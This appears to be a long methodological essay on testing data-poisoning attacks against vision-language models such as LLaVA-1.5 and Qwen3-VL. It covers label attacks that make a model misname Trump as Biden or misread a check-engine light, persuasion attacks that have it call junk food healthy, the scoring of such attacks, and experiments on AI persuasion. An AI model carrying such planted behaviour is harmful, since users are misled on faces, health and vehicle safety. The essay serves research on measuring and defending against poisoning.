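In the Trump task, Shadowcast succeeded more than 95% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 at poison rates above about 1.4%. On MiniGPT-v2, it succeeded on more than half of the test pictures in all four tasks at about the same poison rate.

The other Label Attack used the question "What does this warning light mean?" The poisoned LLaVA-1.5 misidentified a check-engine light as a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. One test picture showed an orange light with the word "CHECK" on it. The clean model read the word and answered that the sign usually indicates a check-engine light. The poisoned model identified it as an orange low-fuel light and advised refueling soon, so the attack could override a word printed in the picture. A driver who followed that advice would refuel and keep driving with an engine fault.

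The rate may be lower for warning lights partly because images of check-engine lights vary more than photographs of one man do. Xu's team searched for logos as well as dashboards, and some lights show a symbol where others show a word. Name matching may also have missed some successes. A person's name is nearly always written the same way, but an assistant can replace "low fuel light" with "your tank is almost empty" or "time to fill up", which a search for the first phrase would miss.

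How precise are these percentages? Suppose a poisoned model gives the attacker's answer for 190 of 200 pictures, a success rate p of 0.95 with n = 200. If the pictures are a random sample of those that users might submit, a standard formula known as the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence, the range is about 91% to 97%. Testing 2,000 pictures instead of 200 would narrow it to about one percentage point on either side.

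But the formula only accounts for chance in the selection of pictures. Training also involves chance, since the order of the examples and the choice of poisoned samples can differ each time. If the tester poisoned a second copy of the model, the attack might succeed on 85% of the pictures or on 99%. The tester can only detect this variation by repeating the training, not by testing the first copy on more pictures. An attacker gets one attempt against a given release of a model, so the worst run matters as well as the average.

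Across Jian and Yang's three training runs, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-2B in the traffic-light task had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, so chance in training had little effect on that result. But every run in the Trump task used the same 200 test photographs, so the average of 79.8% is less precise than it would be with 600 different photographs. The Wilson interval for a single run at 79.5% is about 73% to 85%.

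Comparing the 79.8% with Shadowcast's 95% doesn't show whether newer models are more resistant, because the two attacks work at different stages of training.

The attack worked with different wordings of the question, though its success rate varied somewhat. Jian and Yang asked about the Trump photographs in three ways at a poison rate of 5%, and the success rate varied by at most 8.5 percentage points. Part of that spread may be chance. Xu and colleagues also tried three wordings for each task, none of which appeared in the tuning data, and the attack remained effective with all of them. This is consistent with the model having learned something about the photographs rather than about a particular question. However, the public would use far more than three wordings, and a question that names Trump would be a harder test than another way of asking who he is.

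### Refusals and unfamiliar faces

An attack can look weaker than it is if the model refuses to name people in photographs or is unable to. Before preference tuning, InternVL3.5-8B did not name Biden correctly in any of the 200 test photographs. Jian and Yang attribute the InternVL3.5 models' low scores mainly to a tendency to refuse to identify people.

Shahgir and colleagues give a different reason for the same models' trouble with celebrities, concluding that InternVL3.5-14B fails to recognize most of them. They showed the model four pictures each of 21 famous people and told it to reply with only a name, in a fixed format. Nine of the 84 answers were correct. In ten cases the model replied that it could not identify the person, and in the other 65 it gave a wrong name. It mistook Lionel Messi for Cristiano Ronaldo in two pictures and for a different man in each of the other two. The researchers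 found the smaller versions similarly limited.

These explanations are compatible. Eight of the nine correct answers were for Trump and Barack Obama, whom the 14B model named in every picture. It can evidently recognize some very famous politicians and will name them when the instructions leave little room for refusal. Biden was not among the 21 people, but a model that recognizes Trump and Obama would probably recognize him too. The table of Jian and Yang's results also supports refusal as the explanation. Before tuning, the small InternVL3.5-1B named Biden in 15% of his photographs and the much larger 8B version in none. Larger models can usually recognize more faces, so the 8B version's score of zero is more likely due to a stronger tendency to refuse. To settle the question, a tester could give the 8B model the same photographs with a fixed answer format or a short list of names.

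However, a fixed format pushes a model that doesn't know the answer into guessing, and most of the 14B model's guesses were wrong. If a tester counted any wrong name as a success for the attacker, this unpoisoned model would appear to be badly poisoned. None of its 65 wrong answers was "Joe Biden", so the baseline rate for that answer would still be zero. The attack success rate should therefore count only the name the attacker chose.

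Refusals can also distort the success rate. Two poisoned models might each answer "Biden" for 25 of 200 Trump photographs. The first correctly names Trump in the other 175, while the second refuses 170 times and correctly names Trump five times. Both have a success rate of 12.5%, but the attack has barely affected the first model. The second gives the false name in 25 of the 30 cases where it names anyone, or 83%.

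InternVL3.5-8B may be close to that second case. After poisoning, it answered "Biden" for 12.5% of Trump's photographs and for 12.0% of Biden's own, so its use of that name no longer seemed to depend on which man was pictured. The published rates don't show how often it refused or how often it correctly named Trump, so the strength of the attack on this model remains uncertain. Reporting how often the model gave the attacker's name, the right name, any other name, and no name would remove the doubt. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of privacy, does something similar by counting a refusal as a failure to identify the person but publishing the refusal rates separately.

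Poisoned samples may also make the assistant less likely to refuse to name people. Every preferred answer in Jian and Yang's Trump task names somebody. When they tuned InternVL3.5-8B with the unaltered samples, the share of Biden photographs that it named correctly rose from 0% to 15%. The clean preference data might have contributed, since the model trained on both together. But if the samples caused the rise, an attacker who teaches the assistant a false name also makes it more likely to name people in general.

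Commercial assistants are harder to assess because their makers decide what the assistants may say about a face and can change that policy at any time. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about faces. GPT-4o chose the right celebrity 28% of the time, compared with 29% for random guessing, but correctly answered 78% of the questions about matching high-resolution faces. It could evidently compare faces well, but either could not or would not name them.

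The score doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong choices, because Narayan and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it did not contain a recognizable choice. A model that refused 60% of the questions and got 70% of the others right would also score 28%. They found that GPT-4o often declined to answer questions about age, gender and race, which they attributed to its safety training, but they don't offer that explanation for the celebrity questions. Two large open models in the same test, Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL2-76B, chose the right celebrity about 69% of the time.

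GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so the result doesn't show how current assistants behave, whether from OpenAI or other companies. Anyone testing a commercial assistant first has to measure how often the current version refuses to name people. If the assistant never names people from photographs, an attacker gains little by teaching it a wrong name, unless the poisoning also removes the refusal. A rule against identifying faces would not protect against the warning-light attack.

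### Asking a second question

A user who doubts the answer can ask again, but neither Xu's team nor Jian and Yang tested this, so their success rates apply only to the first reply. The nearest evidence comes from unpoisoned models. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 920 multiple-choice questions about pictures that 11 models had all answered correctly. After one message arguing for a wrong answer, the models' average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

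Even messages that only repeated a false claim, such as that a bird in flight was sitting, could change the models' answers. Average accuracy after simple repetition was 50.9%. GPT-4o kept only 26.4% of its correct answers when the message only repeated the claim, but about 80% or more when the message offered an argument, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

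If models so readily abandon a right answer, a poisoned assistant might also abandon a wrong one. A user who replied "I think that's Donald Trump" could well get an apology and the correct name. That wouldn't show that the assistant had looked at the face again, because it might have agreed just as quickly to a wrong third name, such as Obama. The tester therefore needs to suggest such a name to the same model and record how often it accepts. The tester should also suggest Biden to an unpoisoned model after it correctly names Trump.

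The users most at risk are not those who can supply the right name but those who don't know the man in the picture, who can only ask "Are you sure?" or "How can you tell?" Those questions give no clue that he is Trump. The encoder still produces the same numbers from the photograph, and the assistant's first answer is now part of the text it continues, so it is more likely to repeat the wrong name. But some models change their answer at any sign of doubt, so the outcome is hard to predict without a test.

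Asking the assistant for its reasons may not help much either. Shahgir and colleagues found that models tend to replace a visual comparison with a verbal one once they can name what they see. After they taught a model to call an unfamiliar squiggle a "brick", it matched pictures by noting that both showed a brick, and stopped describing the lines. In another model, they could decode a singer's name from its internal processing of his face, and his band's name from later in that processing. An assistant that has settled on "Biden" might likewise justify the name with facts about Biden. The poisoned answer that described Trump as the 46th president and a former vice president fits this pattern, although the assistant gave those facts without being asked for reasons.

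A question that avoids the name might be more revealing. The user could ask for a description of the man's hair and face, then start a new conversation and ask which politician matches that description. The second conversation contains no picture, so the association between Trump's face and Biden's name would be less likely to influence the answer. This test would work only if the description was accurate, which is in some doubt because the stock sentence that Shadowcast's poisoned model gave for two photographs of Trump doesn't describe his face.

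## Testing whether the assistant gives a fluent false account

A tester can usually check an answer to "Who is this person?" by searching it for a name. A false account in prose can't be checked this way, because an assistant can call a hamburger healthy in many different words. For Persuasion Attacks, Xu and colleagues dropped the rule that an answer must mention the destination concept and not the original one, and their published answers show why.

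### Why a word search fails

For these attacks, the paper shows four pairs of answers from clean and poisoned copies of LLaVA-1.5, two about junk food and two about video games. Searching the junk-food answers for "healthy food" would miss both successful attacks, because the poisoned answers call the food healthy without using that exact phrase. Searching for "healthy" would find both, but it would also find the clean model's statement that a hamburger and fries are "not considered healthy".

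The other half of the rule, which excludes every answer that names the original concept, would throw out the answers the attacker most wants when the attack is meant to persuade. An assistant can mistake Trump for Biden without mentioning Trump, but it has to mention video games to argue for their benefits.

A much cruder rule, counting an answer if its first word is "Yes", sorts all eight answers correctly, so one word is enough here to predict how a whole paragraph scores. The rule would fail if a user asked for a caption or a description of the meal.

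Xu's team instead gave each question and answer to a judge model, GPT-3.5-turbo. In the junk-food task, they asked it whether the exchange mentions that the food is healthy, and in the video game task, whether it mentions that the activity benefits physical health. The judge could reply only yes or no, and it did not see the picture. A bare "Yes" from the assistant would therefore score the same as a detailed explanation, and so would an answer praising a salad that isn't in the photograph. The researchers used human evaluators to assess the quality of the rest of the answer.

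### What the human raters scored

Eleven people completed 18 surveys of 30 answers each, covering 270 answers per task. Equal thirds of these came from the clean model, a copy poisoned with 50 samples and a copy poisoned with 100. For each answer, the rater first decided whether it matched the attacker's target, then rated its coherence and its relevance to the picture from 1 to 5. Raters looked at the picture only for the relevance rating.

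On the first question, the raters agreed with GPT-3.5-turbo 99% of the time, disagreeing on about three answers in each task. This is good evidence that the judge could recognize an answer that calls food healthy. But the raters and the judge answered the same narrow question from the same text, so their agreement can't show whether it was the right question.

The poisoned models' answers remained coherent and relevant to the pictures, though relevance dropped slightly in the junk-food task. The researchers told the raters to ignore whether an answer was factually correct about the target concept. In their example, an answer claims that junk food is healthy because it contains cucumber, and the raters should give it a high relevance score if the picture shows cucumber. This is a reasonable way to separate fluency from truth, but it means that a false answer can receive the highest scores.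 The ratings also don't show whether anyone would believe the answer, which would take a different kind of experiment to test.

The instructions may have favored the poisoned models in two ways. The sample ratings give a 5 for coherence to two answers that call a sandwich healthy, on the grounds that the reasoning is convincing. A short, true answer that hamburgers are not healthy gets only a 3, because it offers no explanation. A longer true answer also gets a 5, so the scale rewards explanation, and explanation is what the poisoned captions taught. (The sample also pairs these answers about food with a question about an activity, apparently by mistake, and still awards the 5s.)

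The relevance scale has a gap too, because a 5 requires everything in the answer to be consistent with the picture but doesn't require the answer to cover everything in the picture. An assistant could praise the lettuce in a hamburger, leave out the fries and still score a 5.

Invented details lower the score only slightly. One sample answer adds apples, oranges and a glass of water that are not in the picture, and its recommended rating is 3. If a quarter of a model's answers invented that much and the rest were perfect, the average would fall by only half a point. A slight drop in average relevance therefore does not rule out many invented foods.

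The design had other weaknesses. Only one person rated each answer, so we can't know how much raters would have disagreed. Each survey contained answers from only one model, so the rater had little to compare them with. The introduction also said the study was about poisoned models, so the raters knew what to look for.

### Correcting for what the clean model already answers

In the video game task, the clean LLaVA-1.5 called the activity good for physical health in about half of the test pictures. If a poisoned copy did so in 60% of them, the poisoning would have had very little effect, although 60% might look like a strong result if a paper reported it without the clean model's rate.

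Suppose that poisoning raises the rate from 50% to 90%. The gain is 40 percentage points. But half of the answers already agreed with the attacker, so only the other half could change in the attacker's favor, and 40 points is 80% of that half. With b for the baseline rate and a for the rate after poisoning, the share of available answers that changed is:

(a − b) / (1 − b)

Researchers who study propaganda and advertising call the equivalent figure for people the persuasion rate. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) traces it to a study of biased news and voting, and explains that the rate leaves out people who already agreed with the message. The same paper describes a backward rate, (a − b) / a, the share of the final answers that the message caused. The table applies both rates to invented figures for two attacks.

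| Invented example | Clean model | Poisoned model | Gain | Share of available answers changed | Share of final false answers due to poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 80% | 44% |
| Junk food | 0% | 80% | 80 points | 80% | 100% |

The video game attack looks stronger if we compare only the poisoned models' rates, but the junk-food attack looks twice as strong if we compare the gains. Yet each attack changed four-fifths of the answers it could have changed. The last column shows the harm the attacker added. In the video game example, more than half of the false answers would have appeared without the attack.

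These formulas assume that poisoning never turns a false answer into a true one. A tester can avoid this assumption by asking both models about the same pictures. Suppose the clean model calls the activity healthy in 100 of 200 pictures and the poisoned model does so in 180. If five of the original 100 switched to "not healthy", then 85 of the other 100 must have switched to "healthy", so the attack's true success rate on those other 100 is 85%.

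The clean model's 50% rate on video games could reflect confident answers that differed from picture to picture, rather than the neutral initial position Xu's team describes. The search terms for these pictures included "child online" and "kids screen", so some of them may not clearly show a game. A picture of a child playing with a toy gives some reason to answer yes. Publishing the clean model's answer for each picture would show whether the answers varied this way.

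The attack on MiniGPT-v2 succeeded on more than half of the pictures in every task. In the video game task, however, an unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 gave the attacker's answer about as often, so MiniGPT-v2's result there is weak evidence that the attack worked unless it is compared with MiniGPT-v2's own baseline.

A control copy of the model, trained on the same texts with unaltered pictures, matters more in this test than in tests of misidentification, because "healthy" can apply to any food, whereas "Joe Biden" fits only one man. Training on 100 texts that all argue for one side might make a model describe any meal more favorably, even if no pictures were altered.

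### Junk food on newer models

Jian and Yang tested their attack on preference tuning with the junk-food task. The table shows how often each poisoned model described junk food as healthy, and how often it described healthy food as healthy.

| Model | Junk food called healthy, 2% poison rate | Junk food called healthy, 5% poison rate | Healthy food called healthy, 2% poison rate | Healthy food called healthy, 5% poison rate |
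|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 97.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.5% | 73.5% | 95.5% | 97.0% |

At the 2% rate, the attack on Qwen3-VL-2B succeeded 79.8% of the time with Trump's name and more often with junk food. A health verdict may be easier to change because the assistant only has to replace "no" with "yes", and a hamburger usually contains something that a person could defend as nutritious. InternVL3.5-8B often refuses to identify people, but there is less reason for it to refuse a question about food.

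Jian and Yang give no baseline rate for this task. The omission can hardly matter for the Qwen models. If the clean Qwen3-VL-2B had called junk food healthy in 5% of the pictures, the attack would still have changed about 97% of the remaining answers. The baseline matters more for InternVL. If it were 30%, a rate of 48.5% after the attack would mean that only about a quarter of the remaining answers had changed. A baseline that high seems unlikely for hamburgers, but LLaVA-1.5's baseline of 50% for video games would also have seemed unlikely.

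High scores in the two columns for healthy food don't show that the damage is limited to hamburgers and fries, because a model that called every meal healthy would score 100% in them. To find out, a tester would have to ask about other unhealthy food, such as doughnuts, pizza and sugary drinks.

Jian and Yang don't print any answers from this task either. Their figures show that the verdict changed, but a reader can't tell whether the models argued for it well, argued badly or just agreed. The set of answers from 2024 is still the best evidence about the arguments themselves.

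### Seeing the wrong meal, or misjudging the right one

One poisoned answer praised broccoli and meat. Another, which the raters received, lists broccoli, carrots and tomatoes. A third, on a poster by Xu and colleagues, mentions only fresh vegetables such as tomatoes and cucumbers. Some of these foods might be in the picture, since hamburgers often contain tomato and pickled cucumber, but broccoli is less likely to be.

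None of the published answers that call the food healthy mentions fries or uses the word "hamburger"; the closest any comes is "sandwich". So the poisoned model was describing a different, healthier meal more than arguing that hamburgers are healthy. Its verdict would have been fair if the image had shown that meal.

The two video game answers also differ in whether the poisoned model recognized what was in the image. In the first, it took a girl's video game for a toy, perhaps a toy car, and credited the activity with improving her balance, muscle strength and cardiovascular health. In the second, it recognized a video game but still called it good for physical health. It suggested gaming as a way to exercise for children who don't like traditional sports, then advised balancing screen time with other activities.

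The first of these is a false perception, an error about what the picture contains, and the second is a false evaluation, an error about what it means. The yes-or-no evaluation with GPT-3.5-turbo gives both the same score. Researchers who study ordinary mistakes by vision-language models already separate these two kinds of error. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning, distinguishes errors of visual perception from errors of knowledge, reasoning and understanding the question. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar division because different kinds of error may need different remedies.

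Shadowcast's captions both describe and praise salads and fruit, so the model would probably learn false perceptions along with the wrong verdict. In a false evaluation, the model still describes the image correctly and changes only its opinion. The second video game answer shows that this can happen, but a handful of published examples can't show how often, and they may not be typical because researchers choose which answers to print.

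A sighted user can look at the photo and notice that the assistant has described broccoli that isn't on the plate. The user needs outside knowledge to catch a false evaluation, such as the claim that gaming builds fitness, because a photograph of a girl with a game controller doesn't contradict it. An attacker who wants people to accept the answer should therefore prefer false evaluations, and a test that counts both kinds of error together could overstate the attacker's success.

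There are exceptions. Most people know that fries are not a health food, whatever the assistant says about vitamins. And blind people can't easily tell when the assistant describes a vegetable that isn't in their photo. Neither team tested the false accounts on VizWiz, whose questions come from blind people.

A tester can often tell the two errors apart by asking one more question. After recording the health verdict, the tester starts a new conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second, and asks only what food the same picture shows. If the assistant lists a hamburger and fries, it can describe the meal correctly and only its verdict is wrong. If it lists broccoli, the poisoning has also changed its description.

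Scoring perception on a large scale takes more preparation. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) gives a judge a useful definition of perception errors, covering misidentified objects, wrong colors or sizes, wrong positions, wrong counts and misread text. The judge compares the model's response with the correct answer. *HALP* (2026) has GPT-4 flag any response that mentions objects that aren't in the image, but gives it only the question, the response and a correct answer. If the correct answer is "No, this is not healthy", such a judge cannot check whether there was broccoli on the plate.

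The judge needs either the picture or a good written account of it. Judging without the picture is still common, and *DreamRealm* (2026) does this in its tests of visual errors. For a poisoning test, one person could list everything edible in each of the 200 test pictures before seeing any answers. The judge would then mark each food in an answer as present or absent, and note whether the answer left out the main item. If the list omitted lettuce that was in the picture, the judge would mark it as invented, so a second person should check the list.

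The tester also needs to define in writing, before the test, what counts as a false verdict, or the scorers will use their own opinions. Most people would accept that a hamburger and fries are not healthy, but video games are less clear because some of them get children to exercise. On a contested political subject, there may be no standard that everyone accepts, but the tester can still measure how much the poisoned model's answers differ from the clean model's.

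### How a loose criterion inflates success

How successful an attack appears can depend greatly on how success is defined, as *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) shows. The study altered seven pictures with faint patterns meant to make models produce one of seven phrases, such as a web address or a false claim about an election. It put ordinary questions about the original and altered pictures to four small open models, then compared the 6,615 resulting pairs of answers.

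| What counts as success | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording of the answer changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A judge model found the change substantial or complete | 46.6% |
| The answer contained anything related to the attacker's phrase | 0.756% |
| The answer contained the phrase or something close to it in meaning | 0.287% |
| The answer contained the phrase almost word for word | 0.030% |

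Whether the attack usually works or almost never works depends on the definition of success. The first and third rows differ by a factor of almost 90, and the factor is still about 62 using the judge's stricter measure of change in the second row. The last row represents just two pairs.

Even the 0.756% figure overstates the effect. Only 4 of the 945 pairs for the false political claim, "the election was rigged and stolen", contained anything related to it, and none came close to its meaning. Liu and Lao's examples of such weak matches include an answer that described a photograph as a collage of text with fragments like "PRESIDENT", and that answer would not give a reader a false belief about an election.

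Liu and Lao checked their judge against another model, Claude Opus 4.7, though they call it a human labeller. The two models agreed well beyond chance on whether the target content was present. This is weaker support than agreement with people would be, because two models can make the same mistakes.

These rates don't predict how well poisoning works, because *VisInject* didn't alter the models' training, but they do show something about scoring. Shadowcast's criterion falls somewhere in the middle of such a scale. It would rightly reject a garbled answer, since the answer has to contain the attacker's verdict, but it accepts that verdict with any reasons or none. A Persuasion Attack is supposed to deliver a misleading account, so the account should be scored separately.

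*LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a study of poisoned text models, offers one way to test for this. Its judge receives a list of the false claims used in the poisoning and gives separate scores for repeating them and for subtler influence, such as unsupported suspicion. In the junk-food task, the list would include claims about protein, vitamins and fiber. In the video game task, the list would omit most of the argument, because the poisoned model's points about reflexes and hand-eye coordination did not come from the published samples. A good judge would therefore also have to assess reasons the attacker never wrote.

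### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge model that sometimes errs can distort both the success rate and the baseline. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for this. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and c the share of real failures that it recognizes. If the judge reports a success rate r, the corrected rate is:

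(r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose the judge correctly identifies 95% of successes (s) and 90% of failures (c), and reports a success rate of 50% for the clean model and 90% for the poisoned one. The corrected rates are about 47% and 94%. The attack therefore changed about 89% of the answers that were not already successes with the clean model, compared with 80% if calculated from the uncorrected rates. The tester estimates s and c by having people label a sample of the answers.

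The sample should include answers from both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge can be much more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In one case, applying the same correction to both models made the better one look worse. Poisoning could easily create such a difference in accuracy. The clean LLaVA-1.5 sometimes conceded a point before giving its verdict, for example that video games can be fun, while the poisoned copies opened with "Yes". A judge might misread answers that begin with a concession more often.

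For Shadowcast, the possible error is small. The raters checked 90 clean answers in each task and disagreed with the judge on about three of all 270. Even if all three had come from the clean model, its baseline would be off by only about three percentage points. Assessing perception and reasons as well is harder, so a judge that does so may not reach 99% agreement with raters.

### A scoring sheet

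A tester could record five things about each answer. The sheet below does this for two published answers from poisoned models, and its coherence entries are estimates. Reporting how often each combination occurs is more useful than averaging the five into one number, which would hide the differences between answers. This is especially true of a false claim with a correct perception, which a user can't catch just by looking at the picture.

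| Entry | What the scorer records | "Healthy" meal with broccoli and meat | Video games as exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the answer gives the attacker's verdict clearly, with reservations or not at all | Clearly | With reservations, since it advises limiting screen time |
| Perception | What the answer adds to the picture, and what important things it leaves out | Adds broccoli and leaves out the fries | Correctly recognizes a video game |
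| Reasons | Which reasons are true, and whether they support the verdict | Vegetables do provide vitamins, but the meal is a hamburger and fries | Games may improve reflexes, but sitting with a controller is not exercise |
| Coherence | A rating from 1 to 5, based on the text alone, by someone who doesn't know which model wrote it | Probably high | Probably high, though the closing advice weakens the verdict |
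| Baseline | The clean model's answer about the same picture | Not healthy | Not good for physical health |

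## Whether people would believe the false account

Xu's team had people rate how coherent the poisoned answers were, but neither they nor Jian and Yang measured whether an answer changed what anyone thought about the meal. Jian and Yang's 97% success rate for junk food on Qwen3-VL-2B would be the same even if no reader believed the answers.

Experiments on how AI-written text affects people's beliefs come closer. Those below used news headlines and political questions rather than photographs of food, and none involved a poisoned assistant, but they give some idea of how far a short, fluent text can move a belief.

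### What a false verdict does, and what a false reason adds

The closest match is a headline experiment in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025). In it, 589 Americans each saw 20 news headlines, some true and some false. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read an AI system's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. For 289 people, the verdict was only "This is true" or "This is false". The other 300 also got a reason, written by the language model GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

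A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and giving a reason raised it by another 0.32. On a scale from 0 to 100, these increases would be about 18 and 8 points. They appear to be measured against people who got a correct verdict. That is the right comparison for a poisoned assistant, because its user gets a false answer in place of a true one.

If the same holds for pictures, most of a Persuasion Attack's effect on people's beliefs would come from the verdict, "Yes, this is healthy", and the sentences about vitamins would add only modestly to it. Scoring only the verdict, as both poisoning teams did, would then be less of a flaw than it seems.

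Whether the reason was logically valid also mattered. Danry and colleagues called a reason valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. For false headlines, people who read invalid reasons gave ratings 0.35 points lower than people who read valid ones. The experiment used roughly equal numbers of each, so a valid reason probably added about 0.5 points and an invalid one about 0.15.

Either kind of poisoned answer could fail to persuade some users. The one that praised broccoli and meat is a fairly sound argument, since such a meal could well be healthy, but a sighted user can see that there is no broccoli. An answer that describes only the hamburger in the picture avoids that risk, but its true statements about lettuce don't show that the whole meal is healthy, and some users would notice.

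People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less affected by the wrong verdicts. Those who said they knew more about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more when the wrong verdict came with a reason. Danry and colleagues suspect these people were overconfident. The study used people's own ratings of their knowledge, so actual knowledge may still protect people from being misled.

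Some features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use, and others made it smaller. The researchers generated five explanations of each kind per headline and used an automatic ranking to pick the best, whereas a poisoned assistant's answers aren't selected this way. But GPT-3 was a much weaker writer than current models. The system in the experiment was also wrong half the time, which gave people reasons to stop trusting it, whereas a poisoned assistant is right about nearly everything else. The experiment measured belief only right after people read the verdict, not how long the effect lasted.

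An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), covers 1,192 people because about half of them rated trivia statements instead of headlines. One of its printed trivia examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The figures above come only from the headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

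### How far a short text moves an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on persuasion by chatbots. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models that had been told to change the person's mind on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

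Some participants read only a 200-word message, which is closer to what a poisoned assistant provides. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and one by GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by a further 2.9 and 3.6 points. A single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, so a poisoned answer could still do harm without a long exchange.

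Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The effect of reading a text once might fade faster than that of a conversation.

A smaller experiment from October 2026 found that persuasive texts by GPT-4, a capable model, changed political opinions no more than neutral texts did, even though GPT-4 adapted them to each reader's profile. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) asked 835 Americans to read a text on each of ten political questions for at least 45 seconds.

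The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Dalmiere's team had only about 160 people per group, and their published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04 on their scale for the difference between GPT-4 and the neutral text. Texts by a small model they had trained to persuade beat the neutral text by about 0.12. The team would probably have noticed an effect that large from GPT-4, but could have missed one smaller than about 0.04. The political questions also differed, and Dalmiere's control group read a text rather than having no persuasive exchange. The British experiment is better evidence for the average effect of a short message because it was much larger and its researchers, unlike Dalmiere's team, registered their plans in advance.

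The October experiment is more useful for what it shows about training. Dalmiere and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and trained it in three stages:

| Training so far | Average change in readers' opinions |
|---|---|
| None (people read a neutral text) | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy websites, mainly to stop the model refusing | 0.103 |
| The same, then persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then preference tuning on stronger and weaker arguments | 0.185 |

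Training on persuasive arguments raised the change by about 0.08, or 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but clear improvement. This somewhat supports the idea that persuasive captions can teach a model to argue persuasively. But the second stage used only persuasive arguments, and the model went through them ten times. Shadowcast's 50 or 100 samples are a small part of an otherwise clean training set, so they would not necessarily produce the same gain.

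The last stage added nothing significant. This result is only limited evidence about Jian and Yang's attack, which also works through preference tuning, because they use it to reverse a verdict rather than to improve an argument. In the headline experiment, the verdict also had more effect than the argument.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for their belief after every message from GPT-5. They used clustering to sort 84 belief records into two groups. In one group of 44, people ended about 4 points from where they started on a 100-point scale. The other 40 moved about 44 points on average, much of it early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back. These groups are small, but an average shift of 5 points from a poisoned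 answer could likewise mean that most readers ignored it and a few believed it completely.

### Whether a falsehood persuades better than the truth

The most persuasive models in the British experiment supplied the most facts, or what looked like facts. Opinions moved 10.6 points when the researchers told models to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when they told models only to be persuasive. But the instruction to focus on facts and evidence often made models less accurate. In fact-checking, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were rated accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

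The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. On its own this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

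David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The same article describes a companion experiment by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, in which brief chats moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less.

The experiment on news headlines seems to show the opposite. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and they suggest that novelty and emotion may be responsible. A simpler explanation is that deception had more room to change the ratings. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much when an honest system agrees, but can raise it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. Danry and colleagues also hadn't registered this comparison in advance.

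An attacker may therefore persuade people as well with a one-sided list of true facts as with a false claim, and the list is harder to refute. The poisoned answers about vitamins and fiber are partly lists like this.

### What changes when the user asked and can see the picture

Most of these experiments used a model that was meant to persuade. In an extreme case, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with competitive debaters, including four world champions. A model in such a contest can answer objections and try another argument. A poisoned assistant gives one false answer in a short paragraph and was not trained to defend it, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect than in these experiments.

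But the user of a poisoned assistant is also less guarded. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in real politics is uncertain. Someone who photographs lunch and asks whether it is healthy has chosen the question and expects information, not persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a survey would sit through long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot, but reading three sentences about a meal takes much less patience.

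What the user already knows probably matters more than either of these differences. In the October experiment, opinions moved most on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico and on enlarging the Supreme Court. They moved least on whether social networks make people stupid and whether public officials should earn the minimum wage. Dalmiere and colleagues think people have firmer opinions about things they know from daily life. If so, the hamburger is a poor target. A driver who asks about a warning light usually doesn't know what it means, and so has little reason to doubt the answer.

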